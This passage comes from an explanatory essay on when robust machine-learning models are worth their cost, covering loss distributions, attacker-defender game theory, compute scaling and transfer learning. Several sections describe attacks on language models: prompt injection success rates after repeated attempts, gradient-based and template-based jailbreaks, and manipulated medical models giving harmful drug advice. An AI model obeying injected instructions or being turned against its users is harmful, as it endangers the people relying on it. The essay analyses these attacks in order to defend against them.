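Researchers have found similar values in real data. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, estimated an index of 0.7, give or take 0.1, for the number of people whose personal data is lost in a single incident. The estimate was the same for different types and sizes of organisation. It implies that a period ten times as long brings roughly 27 times the total losses. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reports indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses. For banks'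 losses from operational failures, it gives values from 0.7 to 1.2 in eight lines of business, although only two were statistically significantly below 1. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) concludes from cyber events between 2008 and 2020 that losses mostly have an infinite mean, whatever the business sector.

Real losses can't be infinite, because there is a limit to what anyone has to lose. But the average loss is hard to estimate in practice, because it depends mainly on a few enormous events and on where that limit lies. These studies also cover cyber incidents in general, which may not resemble attacks on machine-learning models. They are most relevant to models that guard payments or computer networks, where the possible losses are similar, and less relevant to models that sort holiday photographs, where an attack can't cause a billion-dollar loss.

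### Risk aversion and the limits of spending

The break-even formula also assumes that the organisation is *risk-neutral*, meaning it cares only about average outcomes. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, illustrate this with two investments. One has equal chances of gaining $200,000 or losing $100,000, and the other has equal chances of gaining $40,000 or $60,000. Both gain $50,000 on average, so a risk-neutral investor has no preference between them, but a risk-averse investor prefers the second.

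Suppose that a firm has a 1% chance each year of losing $20 million in an attack, and that a robust model would remove this risk but add $300,000 a year in losses from ordinary errors. The expected loss from attacks is $200,000 a year, so a risk-neutral firm would keep the standard model. But if the attack would bankrupt it, the firm might reasonably accept the extra $100,000, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they get back on average. The firm could instead buy insurance and keep its more accurate model, but *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* warns that such heavy-tailed losses may be difficult to insure.

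A bankrupt firm loses only what it owns, and its customers or the public bear the rest of the damage. A firm that counts only its own losses may therefore choose the standard model even when it would not if it counted everyone's. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that market incentives are enough, because companies compete to be first and to keep development costs low. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose unsafe design led to two crashes that killed 346 people.

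Gordon and Loeb modelled how much a firm should spend to protect its information. The firm keeps spending until another dollar reduces its expected loss by only one dollar. Suppose the expected loss is $400,000 and the first $100,000 of spending halves it. A second $100,000 would reduce the loss by only about $67,000 more. In one of the cases they analyse, the best amount to spend is exactly $100,000, or 25% of the original expected loss.

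Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend is at most about 37% of the expected loss for two broad families of formulas linking spending to the chance of a breach. Willemson showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that this limit does not hold in general. He constructed examples that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions but where the best amount is close to 50%, and others where it is close to 100% if one technical condition is relaxed.

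The 37% figure would suit robust models poorly anyway, because Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm can increase its protection in tiny steps with no fixed cost. An organisation usually chooses between a few models, each with its own training cost and accuracy. A weaker limit applies to a risk-neutral organisation. The total cost of robustness, including the cost of extra errors on ordinary inputs, should be less than the expected harm from attacks on the standard model, because no defence can prevent more harm than that.

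Another of their results supports the case against robust models. In the second family of formulas, protecting something very vulnerable is so expensive that the firm does better to spend nothing. With a potential loss of $400,000 and their illustrative values, this happens when an attack has more than about a 70% chance of succeeding. Standard image classifiers are more vulnerable than that to a well-informed attacker, and making them robust is expensive, so some organisations may be in this position.

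Gordon and Loeb, however, exclude catastrophic losses. They assume the loss is below some very large amount, because few people would be risk-neutral about a larger one, and they say the model is not meant for protecting national or public assets. They also leave out cases where one investment protects several things that might fail together. Their model is therefore useful for a bank's loan filter but gives little guidance on the biological risks that worry Anthropic and OpenAI.

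### Whether the defence would stop a severe attack

A severe attack is a reason to use a robust model only if the model would stop it. The best CIFAR-10 models resist about three quarters of attacks within the usual budget. Suppose a model resists 74% of attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance that it resists two attempts is 0.74 × 0.74, or 55%, and the chance that it resists all of ten attempts is 0.74<sup>10</sup>, or about 5%.

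If the standard model always fails at the first attempt, the robust model prevents 74% of the harm from attackers who try once but only 5% of the harm from attackers who try ten times. Going from one attempt to ten therefore reduces the benefit of using the robust model by a factor of 15, as much as if the attack were a fifteenth as harmful.

Attempts on a real model may not be independent. If an attack fails on an image once, it may fail on that image every time, so an attacker who has to use that image may never succeed. But an attacker who has a copy of the model and many images to choose from can test them in private and submit only one that works. Against this attacker, a robust accuracy of 74% may give almost no protection.

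Tests of language models show how wrong the independence assumption can be. The tests use *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with strong prompt injection attacks, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the attacks' success rates after one, ten and 100 attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results for two later models. The table's column for independent attempts is calculated from the single-attempt success rate.

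| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Success if independent | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

Repeated attempts succeeded less often than the calculation predicts, probably because some situations remain hard to attack however many times someone tries. Persistence still raised the success rate against Opus 4.5 from about one in 20 to nearly two in three. VentureBeat reports a similar increase for Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. The safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%, so they stopped only about a quarter of the persistent attackers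 who would otherwise have succeeded.

Opus 5 did much better. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against it, compared with 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios when Anthropic tested the model as a web-browsing assistant. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%, which might be too high for a system where one success would be disastrous. But a defence this strong would prevent most of the harm from all but the most persistent attackers.

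Even a weaker defence is more useful if the developer monitors for failed attacks. TIME reports that Anthropic removes users who persistently try to jailbreak its models. Suppose a model resists 74% of attempts, and the developer has a 50% chance of blocking the attacker after each failed one. The attacker then has at most a 41% chance of ever succeeding, however many attempts they are willing to make. If a standard model gives in to the first attempt, there are no failed attempts to detect. Raff and colleagues mostly present measures outside the model as a cheaper alternative to robust models, but here monitoring and robustness make each other more effective.

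### Whether severity can justify any expense

If the possible harm has no upper limit, the break-even attack rate falls to zero. Any loss of accuracy or increase in compute would then be justified to prevent any possible attack, however unlikely. The same reasoning would justify every other precaution, including not deploying the model, so it could not help anyone choose between them.

One answer is to base the harm ratio only on the harm an attacker could do through the particular system, as with the $20,000 loan. Gordon and Loeb offer another, stressing that the value of protection depends on how much it reduces the expected loss. Suppose that a successful attack would cause $1 billion in losses and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. A defence that reduces this chance by only 5% is worth $5,000 a year to a risk-neutral organisation, and another precaution may reduce the expected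 loss more for the same money.

Ordinary errors can be severe too. If a robust model for reading medical scans misses more tumours than a standard one, patients may die as a result. A tumour missed because of an attack does no more harm to the patient than one missed by accident, so the harm ratio for these errors is about 1. An organisation that counts the worst result of an attack but only the average result of an ordinary error will overestimate the value of robustness.

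An organisation can also restrict the defence to inputs that could lead to extreme harm. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes filters that block only a narrow class of information about weapons. They are not meant to stop someone from learning a single widely available fact, such as the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin. Anthropic expected the filters to add only moderate computation and said it might remove them if the model proved less dangerous than it feared.

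An adversarially trained image classifier's lower accuracy affects every input it handles, including those where a mistake would hardly matter. A bank could limit the loss of accuracy in fraud detection by using two models, a robust one for its largest transfers and a standard one for everything else.

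## The reply from future attackers

Attackers decide whether to attack based on what they would gain, how much money and effort an attempt would take, and whether there is an easier way to get the same thing. All of these can change while a model is in use, and the attack rate can change with them. A company that rejects a robust model because few people attack it today is assuming that the rate will stay the same.

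Raff and colleagues also expect attackers to turn to the model once a company has closed the easier routes, so they recommend long-term plans for robustness. Their disagreement with people who favour robust models is therefore partly about when to deploy them.

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, describe how this could happen in health insurance. Suppose an insurer pays to remove a mole only if a classifier finds signs of skin cancer in a photograph. The easiest fraud is to send a photograph of another patient's mole. If the insurer starts checking that the photograph shows the right patient, the next step is to alter that patient's real photograph imperceptibly. Finlayson and colleagues had already shown that this can work. Their classifier labeled a mole harmless with more than 99% confidence, then malignant with 100% confidence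 after a change too small to see. Better identity checks would thus increase attacks on the insurer's classifier.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

Samsinger and colleagues modelled these decisions as a game. The defender has a batch of inputs to classify and chooses between a standard model and a robust one. The attacker controls at most a share ρ<sub>max</sub> of the inputs and decides whether to attack them. Neither player knows the other's choice in advance.

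A successful attack earns the attacker *R*, a failed one costs *F*, and every attempt costs *C* in computation or fees. If an attempt succeeds with probability *a*, the attacker's average profit from it is

$$aR-(1-a)F-C=(R+F)(a-\mu),\qquad \mu=\frac{C+F}{R+F}$$

Attacks are profitable when their success rate is above the threshold μ. Suppose a successful fraud pays $200 and each attempt costs $2. If a failed attempt costs nothing extra, μ is 2/200, or 1%, so fraud is profitable even if 98 of 100 attempts fail. If each failure also costs the fraudster $100, because the bank closes an account that took work to open, μ rises to 102/300, or 34%.

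The defender gains from each correct answer and loses from each error. As in Samsinger and colleagues' comparison of published models, every error brings an equal loss and robust training costs nothing extra. Samsinger and colleagues also expect the robust and non-robust models to cost about the same to run, because they have the same architecture. The defender therefore prefers the robust model when the attack rate is above the break-even rate ρ\*.

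Each player's *best response* is the choice with the highest payoff given what the other player does. Attacking a model is worthwhile if its robust accuracy is below 1 − μ, which leads to four possible outcomes.

| Where attacks pay | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Against neither model | Never attacks | Uses the standard model |
| Against both models | Always attacks | Uses the robust model if ρ<sub>max</sub> is above ρ\*, otherwise the standard one |
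| Only against the standard model, and ρ<sub>max</sub> is below ρ\* | Always attacks | Uses the standard model |
| Only against the standard model, and ρ<sub>max</sub> is above ρ\* | Attacks some of the time | Uses each model some of the time |

In the last row, no fixed pair of choices is stable. If the defender uses the standard model, the attacker attacks. The defender then does better with the robust model, which makes attacks unprofitable. Once the attacker stops, the defender does better with the standard model again.

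Samsinger and colleagues prove that this case has exactly one *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Both players choose at random in it. If *s* and *r* are again the shares of attacked inputs that the standard and robust models get right, the defender uses the standard model with probability

$$q=\frac{r-(1-\mu)}{r-s}$$

and the attacker attacks just often enough to make the overall attack rate ρ\*. In Bunzel's example, the robust model gets 75.28% of attacked inputs right and breaks even at an attack rate of 7.3%. If the standard model gets none right and μ is 34%, the defender uses the standard model about 12% of the time. Attacks then succeed 34% of the time on average, so the attacker gains nothing by attacking more or less often. At an attack rate of 7.3% the two models make equally many errors, so the defender has no reason to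 change either.

Samsinger and colleagues doubt that real players would ever reach this equilibrium. They also call it very unstable, because a small change in one player's mixture gives the other a reason to make a fixed choice.

### When a robust model deters attackers

Samsinger and colleagues think μ is close to zero in practice, because most crimes of this kind go unpunished and the reward is much larger than the cost of an attempt. A rational attacker then always attacks, even when the chance of success is slight, and the attack rate equals ρ<sub>max</sub>. A company in this position can expect attacks on every input that attackers can reach, so it should find out how many there are.

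A robust model deters these attackers only if its robust accuracy is above 1 − μ. When μ is 1%, the model must get more than 99% of attacked inputs right. A model that gets 75.28% right would still prevent three quarters of the errors, but the attacker would keep trying. The bank could change this by penalizing failed attempts. In the $200 fraud example, a penalty above about $63 per failure would make attacks on this model unprofitable. Samsinger and colleagues likewise suggest that defenders raise μ by making attacks more expensive, reducing the reward or supporting law enforcement.

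Deterrence also makes the robust model worth using at lower attack rates, because if nobody attacks it, its only disadvantage is lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. In Bunzel's example, the standard model is 99.5% accurate on those inputs and the robust model is 5.9 points less accurate. If the robust model deters all attacks, it is better when attackers would otherwise attack more than 5.9% of inputs. Without deterrence, the threshold is 7.3%. A company that deters attackers this way will see no attacks and may conclude that it never needed the robust model. If it switches back to the standard model, attackers will have a reason to return.

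Before they start, attackers may have to study the target, train a copy of the model or hire an expert. In the game, they pay for this whether or not they attack, so it doesn't affect their decision. Suppose instead that they pay only if they attack. An attacker who controls 1,000 inputs, earns $200 per success and spends $2 per attempt can make $198,000 from the standard model or about $47,000 from the robust one, before preparation costs. If preparation costs $250,000, neither attack is worthwhile. If automated attack tools reduce that to $100,000, only the attack on the standard model becomes profitable. A robust model can therefore deter some attackers even when μ is 1%.

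The attacker in the game also has no other way to make money. One way to include Raff and colleagues' argument about easier routes is to add the profit from the best alternative to the cost of an attempt. If stealing passwords earns the fraudster more than $198 for the same effort, attacking even a standard model is pointless. If better login security reduces that profit to $120, the effective cost of an attempt on the model is $122 and μ is 61%. The fraudster then goes back to stealing passwords if the model's robust accuracy is above 39%. If the bank stops password theft completely, μ falls to 1% and the model needs a robust accuracy above 99% to deter the fraudster. Better security elsewhere gives a bank more reason to use a robust model, but makes the model less likely to deter attackers.

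### Whether more computation favours attackers or defenders

Future attackers and defenders will both have more computing power. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured how the compute needed for an attack changes as the defender uses more compute for adversarial training. Their main experiments used Pythia language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, adapted to tasks such as recognising spam.

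The attacker adds ten *tokens* (words or word fragments) to the end of a message. A program uses gradients to find promising replacements for these tokens and keeps the one that most increases the chance of a wrong answer. To make a model robust, Howe and colleagues trained it in rounds. In each round, they added 200 newly attacked messages to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 messages drawn from the pool and the original data.

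They estimated compute from the size of the model. Running a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens takes about 2*ND* arithmetic operations, and computing the gradients takes another 4*ND*. Defence compute includes both the search for attacked messages and the training on them. Attack compute is the compute needed to attack a single message. For each model, they plotted the attack compute needed for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training.

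With both quantities on logarithmic scales, a slope of 1 would mean that the attacker has to double their compute whenever the defender does. The slope was below 1 for every model size. At a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much compute would force the attacker to use only twice as much. For a model of fixed size, the balance therefore shifts towards the attacker as both sides use more compute. But the curves moved in the defender's favour as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, sufficiently large models could take more compute to attack than to defend.

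The slope does not show which side uses more compute in total. The defender does adversarial training once and it protects against every message, while the attacker uses compute on each message and, at a 2% success rate, needs about 50 messages for one success. But an attack can take little compute. In the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of the compute of the model's original training succeeded half the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time after a small amount of it. For the largest Pythia model, a millionth of the original training is about 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations, which a modern graphics processor can do in minutes.

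Accuracy on ordinary messages usually stayed the same or improved during adversarial training. If this held for a deployed classifier, the accuracy gap would be close to zero, and the compute needed for training would be the main remaining objection to robustness. However, adversarial training gave no model reliable protection when the attacker put the tokens at the start of the message instead of the end. Howe and colleagues also tested only one kind of defence, and they think more efficient ways of finding attacked examples could shift the balance towards defenders.

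In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed data from Howe and colleagues under a preregistered plan and found that the compute needed to bring attack success below 10% grows roughly as *N*<sup>0.60</sup>, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger would need about four times as much compute for defence but ten times as much for its original training, so adversarial training would become a smaller share of the total. The estimate applies to one family of classifiers, and Howe and colleagues varied their training recipe with model size. It also assumes a fixed target against a given attack, whereas future attackers may use more compute.

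Attackers can choose among methods too, and will prefer one that takes little compute. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured the compute needed to get harmful answers from language models in half of all cases. A gradient-based attack took 20 trillion operations on a model with 0.5 billion weights and 400 trillion on one with 7 billion. Trying ready-made prompt templates took 8 trillion operations on the smaller model and 23 trillion on the larger, which a modern graphics processor can do in about a second. The 20-fold increase for the gradient-based attack would not deter anyone who could use the templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that defenders should aim to raise the compute needed for the easiest attack until it deters realistic attackers, rather than seek perfect robustness. For now, the small amount of compute the templates need supports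 Samsinger and colleagues' assumption that each attempt costs very little.

### How soon to switch to a robust model

Suppose that 0.1% of a model's inputs are attacks today and that this rate doubles every year. A robust model with a break-even attack rate of 1.5% becomes the better choice after 3.9 years, and one with a break-even rate of 17% does so after 7.4 years. The 1.5% rate fits Bunzel's example if a successful attack does five times as much harm as an ordinary error. The 17% rate is what Samsinger and colleagues report for the network from Mądry and colleagues, if a successful attack and an ordinary error do equal harm.

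A company that retrains its model every three months can reconsider each time whether to switch to the robust model. The attack rate rises by only 19% in a quarter, so switching slightly late does little damage. In Bunzel's example with a harm ratio of 5, switching one quarter too late adds harm equal to about 5,400 ordinary errors per million inputs during that quarter. Using the robust model today, at an attack rate of 0.1%, would add about 55,000. The company should therefore wait, provided it can tell when the attack rate approaches the threshold.

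A manufacturer that builds a model into a device and can't update it for ten years has to choose between the robust and standard models now. If the device handles the same number of inputs each year, the better choice depends on the average attack rate over its life. The rate can't double for the whole ten years, because it would pass 100%. If attackers can reach at most 10% of inputs, the rate levels off after 6.6 years and averages about 4.8%. The robust model is then the better choice if its break-even rate is 1.5%, although it does worse than the standard one for nearly the first four years. If its break-even rate is 17%, the standard model is better throughout.

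The answer depends on both assumptions about attackers. If they can reach only 1% of inputs, the standard model is better for the device at either threshold. It is also better if the attack rate doubles every two years instead of every year, because the rate then averages only 0.9% over ten years.

Attacks may also increase suddenly. In Samsinger and colleagues' game, attacks on a given model are either profitable or not, so a small fall in their cost can raise the attack rate from zero to ρ<sub>max</sub>. Real attackers differ in skill and expenses, which should make the change less abrupt, but a new method could still spread within weeks. If the attack rate in the example jumped to 10% just after the company had retrained its standard model, the extra harm over the next quarter would equal about 320,000 errors per million inputs. The company would lose as much by using the robust model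 unnecessarily for nearly six quarters. It should therefore switch now only if it expects such a jump within about a year and a half.

### The value of waiting

A company that waits may also get a better robust model. Robust models have improved considerably since Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network, so a company that has waited since then has avoided years of extra errors and can now choose a more accurate model.

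Waiting also lets a company see which attacks it has to defend against. Going by Howe and colleagues' experiments, a company that trained its spam filter against text added to the end of messages would have little protection once attackers moved the text to the beginning, and would have to pay for adversarial training again.

A company may be able to compromise between full robustness now and none until later by giving its model light adversarial training at first and adding computation if attacks appear. *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, a 2025 paper, tested whether models that process images become harder to attack when they use more computation for each request. A model with only light adversarial training benefited notably when the perturbation budget was 16/255, but little when the budget was larger. The compromise would therefore help only against attacks within such a budget.

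All these advantages depend on being able to replace or strengthen the model in time. Finlayson and colleagues considered this problem in medicine, where hospital systems are notoriously hard to update. They compared the choice of when to act with the *procrastination principle* of early internet design, which was to leave problems unsolved until they arose. Acting early could make medical systems more resilient before attacks begin, but it could also commit hospitals and regulators to a mistaken idea of what attackers will do and leave them less able to respond to unexpected threats.

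Finlayson and colleagues found no sophisticated adversarial attacks in health care, but they argued that the motives already existed. Some doctors bill for more expensive services than they provide. The website of the Endocrine Society, a professional body, recommended leaving out a true diagnosis of metabolic syndrome for patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject that combination. It advised billing instead for the specific conditions that make up the syndrome. Raff and colleagues' objection that an attacker would first have to break into a hospital's systems does not apply to doctors, who create the records and images they send to insurers.

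Even so, Finlayson and colleagues opposed keeping vulnerable models out of medicine until they become robust. They thought waiting could do more harm than good, because the models might improve care for millions of people and adequate robustness was not close. They suggested smaller steps, such as storing a digital fingerprint of each image when the camera takes it, so that investigators could detect later changes. Raff and colleagues likewise recommend protection outside the model. A fingerprint would not catch a doctor who fools a classifier by holding the camera at a particular angle.

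Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objected that even these recommendations might do more harm than good, because adversarial examples closely resemble the workarounds people use to fix a system's mistakes. In one of Finlayson and colleagues' own examples, a doctor whose patient badly needs an opioid painkiller might add particular phrases to the record to get past an insurer's model that would wrongly refuse it. Preventing this "attack" would harm the patient.

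More recent work extends the warning to language models, but the attacks were still carried out by researchers. In 2025, *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reported manipulated models that recommended ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease. The paper lists drug companies and health-care providers among those who could exploit such methods. This is evidence that the attacks are possible and that someone might profit from them, but not that they have become more common.

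The case against waiting is stronger for companies that supply models to many others. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* warns that a compromise of one supplier could put dozens or hundreds of medical institutions at risk. The paper is about tampering with training data, which adversarial training is not designed to prevent, but a shared model vulnerable to adversarial examples would expose its users in a similar way. If each hospital has to test a replacement before using it, some will keep the vulnerable model long after the supplier has fixed it. A supplier that retrains every quarter may therefore be in nearly the same position as the maker of a device that can't be updated.

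## The reply that robust training gives better representations

An organisation that expects no attacks might still choose a robust model if robust training improved it in some other way. If robust training made the model more accurate on ordinary inputs, for example, the accuracy gap *z* in the break-even formula would be negative. The model would then be worth using even at an attack rate of zero, unless the training cost outweighed the gain.

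Some researchers expect robust training to give better representations because it trains a network to ignore changes that people can't see. Tsipras and colleagues argued that such a network should respond to pictures more as people do. If it relies on outlines and body parts instead of faint patterns in the pixels, it may also keep working when the pictures or the task change.

### Robust and non-robust features

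Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made this idea precise. They define a *feature* as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. Suppose that the task is to tell cats from dogs, with the label *y* equal to +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and that every feature *f* has an average of zero and the same spread. A feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label:

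$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y\,f(x)\right]>0$$

It is *robust* if it remains useful after an attacker has made the most damaging change δ that the threat model allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\right]>0$$

A useful feature that fails the second test is *non-robust*. For example, a faint pattern in the fur might have an average *y f*(*x*) of 0.3, which an attacker can lower by 0.5. A measure of ear shape might have an average of 0.6, which an attacker can lower by only 0.1. Standard training uses both features, but under attack the fur pattern points to the wrong animal, while ear shape still points to the right one.

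To find out whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 in which the labels look wrong. For each training image, they picked another class at random and made an adversarial change, too small to notice, that caused a standard network to answer with that class. They then labelled the altered image with the new class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". A person could learn nothing from this collection, because the labels have no visible connection with the pictures. But a new network trained on it classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original collection and 10% for guessing.

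In a harder version, Ilyas and colleagues moved all the images of a class to the same wrong class. Ear shape and every other visible feature then consistently indicated the wrong class, but the new network still classified 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly. It could only have learned to do this from the adversarial changes.

Ilyas and colleagues also removed most of the non-robust features from the training images. For each image, they took an unrelated one and adjusted its pixels until both produced nearly the same internal activations in an adversarially trained network, then gave the adjusted image the first image's label. Standard training on these images produced a network with good accuracy on both ordinary and attacked test images. When they used a standard network to adjust the images instead, the network trained on them had almost no robustness.

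These experiments partly undermine the reply, because they show that the patterns a robust network ignores contain real information about the label. Robust features can make up for losing this information only where the non-robust features stop being reliable, such as on a different task.

Later papers have questioned how cleanly robust and non-robust features divide. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A robust network might then be ignoring details that a person would use. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in the way natural ones are. If they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that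 some adversarial examples don't use non-robust features and instead exploit weaknesses in one network's weights, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for.

### Looking inside a robust network

The last layer of a classifier works on a list of numbers that the earlier layers compute from the image. This list is called the image's *representation*, and in ResNet-50, a widely used image network, it has 2,048 numbers. A good representation makes the differences that matter easy to pick out.

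In 2019, Engstrom and colleagues tested representations by trying to turn them back into pictures. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) describes the method, which adjusts the pixels of a starting image until its representation is as close as possible to that of a target photograph. The result roughly resembles the target when the network is robust, but not when it is standard. Two pictures can therefore have nearly the same representation in a standard network and still look quite different to a person.

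Tsipras and colleagues displayed the gradient of the loss with respect to the input pixels as an image. It looked like noise for standard networks but followed the edges of the object for robust ones. They also ran attacks that allowed much larger perturbations than those used in training. Attacks on standard networks produced noisy versions of the original image, while attacks on robust networks often produced images that a person might assign to another class.

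The clearer gradients of robust models could be valuable to an organisation that has to explain its model's decisions. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. For example, an explanation that mentions only ears and tails would leave out much of what a standard classifier uses. But most of the evidence consists of pictures that look clearer to the researchers, and Tsipras and colleagues call their own experiments exploratory. Clear gradients make a model easier to inspect, but that doesn't yet show that an inspector would catch more of its mistakes.

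### Moving a network to a new task

Better representations should matter most in *transfer learning*, in which a developer takes a network trained on one large collection of images and retrains part or all of it for another task. Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, compared four ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, one in the standard way and three with adversarial training. They then retrained the last part of each network, without adversarial training, on six smaller collections, using from 100 images to the whole training set.

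The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images for the standard network and the best robust one. SVHN is a collection of house numbers cut from street photographs.

| Training images for the new task | SVHN, standard | SVHN, robust | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.5% | 37.9% | 48.5% | 51.9% |
| 400 | 37.3% | 62.0% | 66.8% | 71.7% |
| 1,600 | 62.1% | 77.8% | 79.7% | 83.8% |
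| 6,400 | 82.6% | 90.5% | 87.3% | 90.9% |
| 25,600 | 92.2% | 94.4% | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| All | 95.3% | 96.0% | 95.4% | 95.9% |

The robust network was better throughout, although it classified only 57.9% of ImageNet's test images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. On house numbers, it did as well with 400 images as the standard network did with 1,600. Labeling 1,200 fewer images would save $24,000 if a specialist charged $20 per image, but only $60 at five cents per image.

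With all the data, the advantage falls to less than a percentage point. It also stops mattering in some tasks, because a network trained from scratch on all the house numbers reached 96.5% and beat both networks pretrained on ImageNet. Tsipras and colleagues had found a similar pattern without transfer. Adversarial training raised accuracy on ordinary images when there were few training examples, especially for handwritten digits, and lowered it when there were many.

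Utrera and colleagues also looked for signs that the robust network had learned the new task in a more human way. They estimated which training image had most influenced each network's prediction for each CIFAR-10 test image. With 3,200 training images, this image was from the same class as the test image 78.6% of the time for the robust network and 55.1% of the time for the standard one. The networks' accuracies differed by only about four points, so the robust network seems to have relied more on examples that resemble the test image.

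Transfer learning also lets an organisation avoid the extra computation of adversarial training. It can download a robust ImageNet network that somebody else has trained, and retraining that network takes the same computation as retraining a standard one. But the retrained model may not be robust. According to Utrera and colleagues, *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) found that networks lose robustness as developers retrain more of their layers. These experiments are therefore a reason to start from a robust network, but not necessarily to deploy one.

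A developer who wants the final model to be robust can retrain fewer layers. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* reports that this was three times as fast as retraining on attacked images from the new task. The resulting models were more accurate on ordinary images but less robust.

### Which budgets help

In a larger comparison, Salman and colleagues trained four sizes of network on ImageNet, both in the standard way and robustly with nine different budgets. They then transferred each network to 12 tasks, such as recognising aircraft models, bird species or pet breeds. They used both *fixed-feature* transfer, which keeps the representation unchanged and trains only a new last layer, and *full-network* transfer, which retrains every weight.

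With fixed features, the best robust network beat the best standard one on all 12 tasks, by an average of 5.2 percentage points and a median of 2.7. Much of the average came from gains of 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 points on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. With full retraining, which usually gives higher accuracy, the average gain was about 0.8 points, and on three tasks the robust network matched the standard one or did slightly worse. Robust starting networks also did slightly better when Salman and colleagues used them to locate and outline objects in photographs.

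These budgets limit the total size of a change, not the change to each pixel value. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, the square root of the sum of the squared changes must not exceed ε. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a budget of 3 is enough to move every value by about two brightness levels out of 255, and a budget of 0.05 is enough for a thirtieth of a level. Moving every value by 8 levels, as the usual 8/255 limit allows, would need a total budget of about 12.

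The table shows fixed-feature accuracy for ResNet-50 with two of these budgets.

| Task | Standard | ε = 0.05 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 57.9% | 63.1% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6% | 83.8% | 94.8% |
| Aircraft models | 37.3% | 39.7% | 39.3% |
| Car models | 44.5% | 46.7% | 40.3% |
| Dishes of food | 65.5% | 66.0% | 58.9% |
| Breeds of pet | 90.9% | 91.2% | 82.5% |
| Bird species | 48.4% | 48.2% | 37.1% |

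At a budget of 3, the robust ResNet-50 was worse than the standard one on nine of the 12 tasks. The problem remains after full retraining. Salman and colleagues trained six other kinds of network at this budget, retrained them fully and published results for seven tasks. The robust versions of all six did better on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but on the other five tasks they did better in only one of 30 comparisons.

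Salman and colleagues suspected that CIFAR is different because its images are only 32 pixels wide. Enlarging them to ImageNet's size turns each original pixel into a block about seven pixels wide, so even the smallest detail covers many pixels and a perturbation within a small budget can't erase it. But bird species may differ in a marking that covers very few pixels, and robust training at a large budget makes the network insensitive to it.

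To test this, they shrank the images for every task to 32 pixels and enlarged them again. On pet breeds, the robust network with a budget of 3 then scored 69% and the standard one 54%, compared with 83% and 91% on the sharp originals. The six collections that Utrera and colleagues used also have low resolution, which probably explains part of their success with large budgets. A robust starting network may therefore help an organisation that works with small or blurred images, but an organisation that needs fine detail should use a very small budget or none.

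The headline results may also overstate the gains on sharp images, because most of the best results come from the widest network. When Salman and colleagues adversarially trained this network with a budget of 0.01, its fixed-feature accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10 points higher than the standard version's. On the other three networks, the same budget changed accuracy by between −1.6 and +2.5 points. Either the widest network benefits unusually from extremely slight adversarial training, or its standard version was an unusually weak baseline. With ResNet-50, the best robust version gains only half a point on food classification and a tenth of a point on scene classification, compared with 3.6 and 2.8 points in the headline results.

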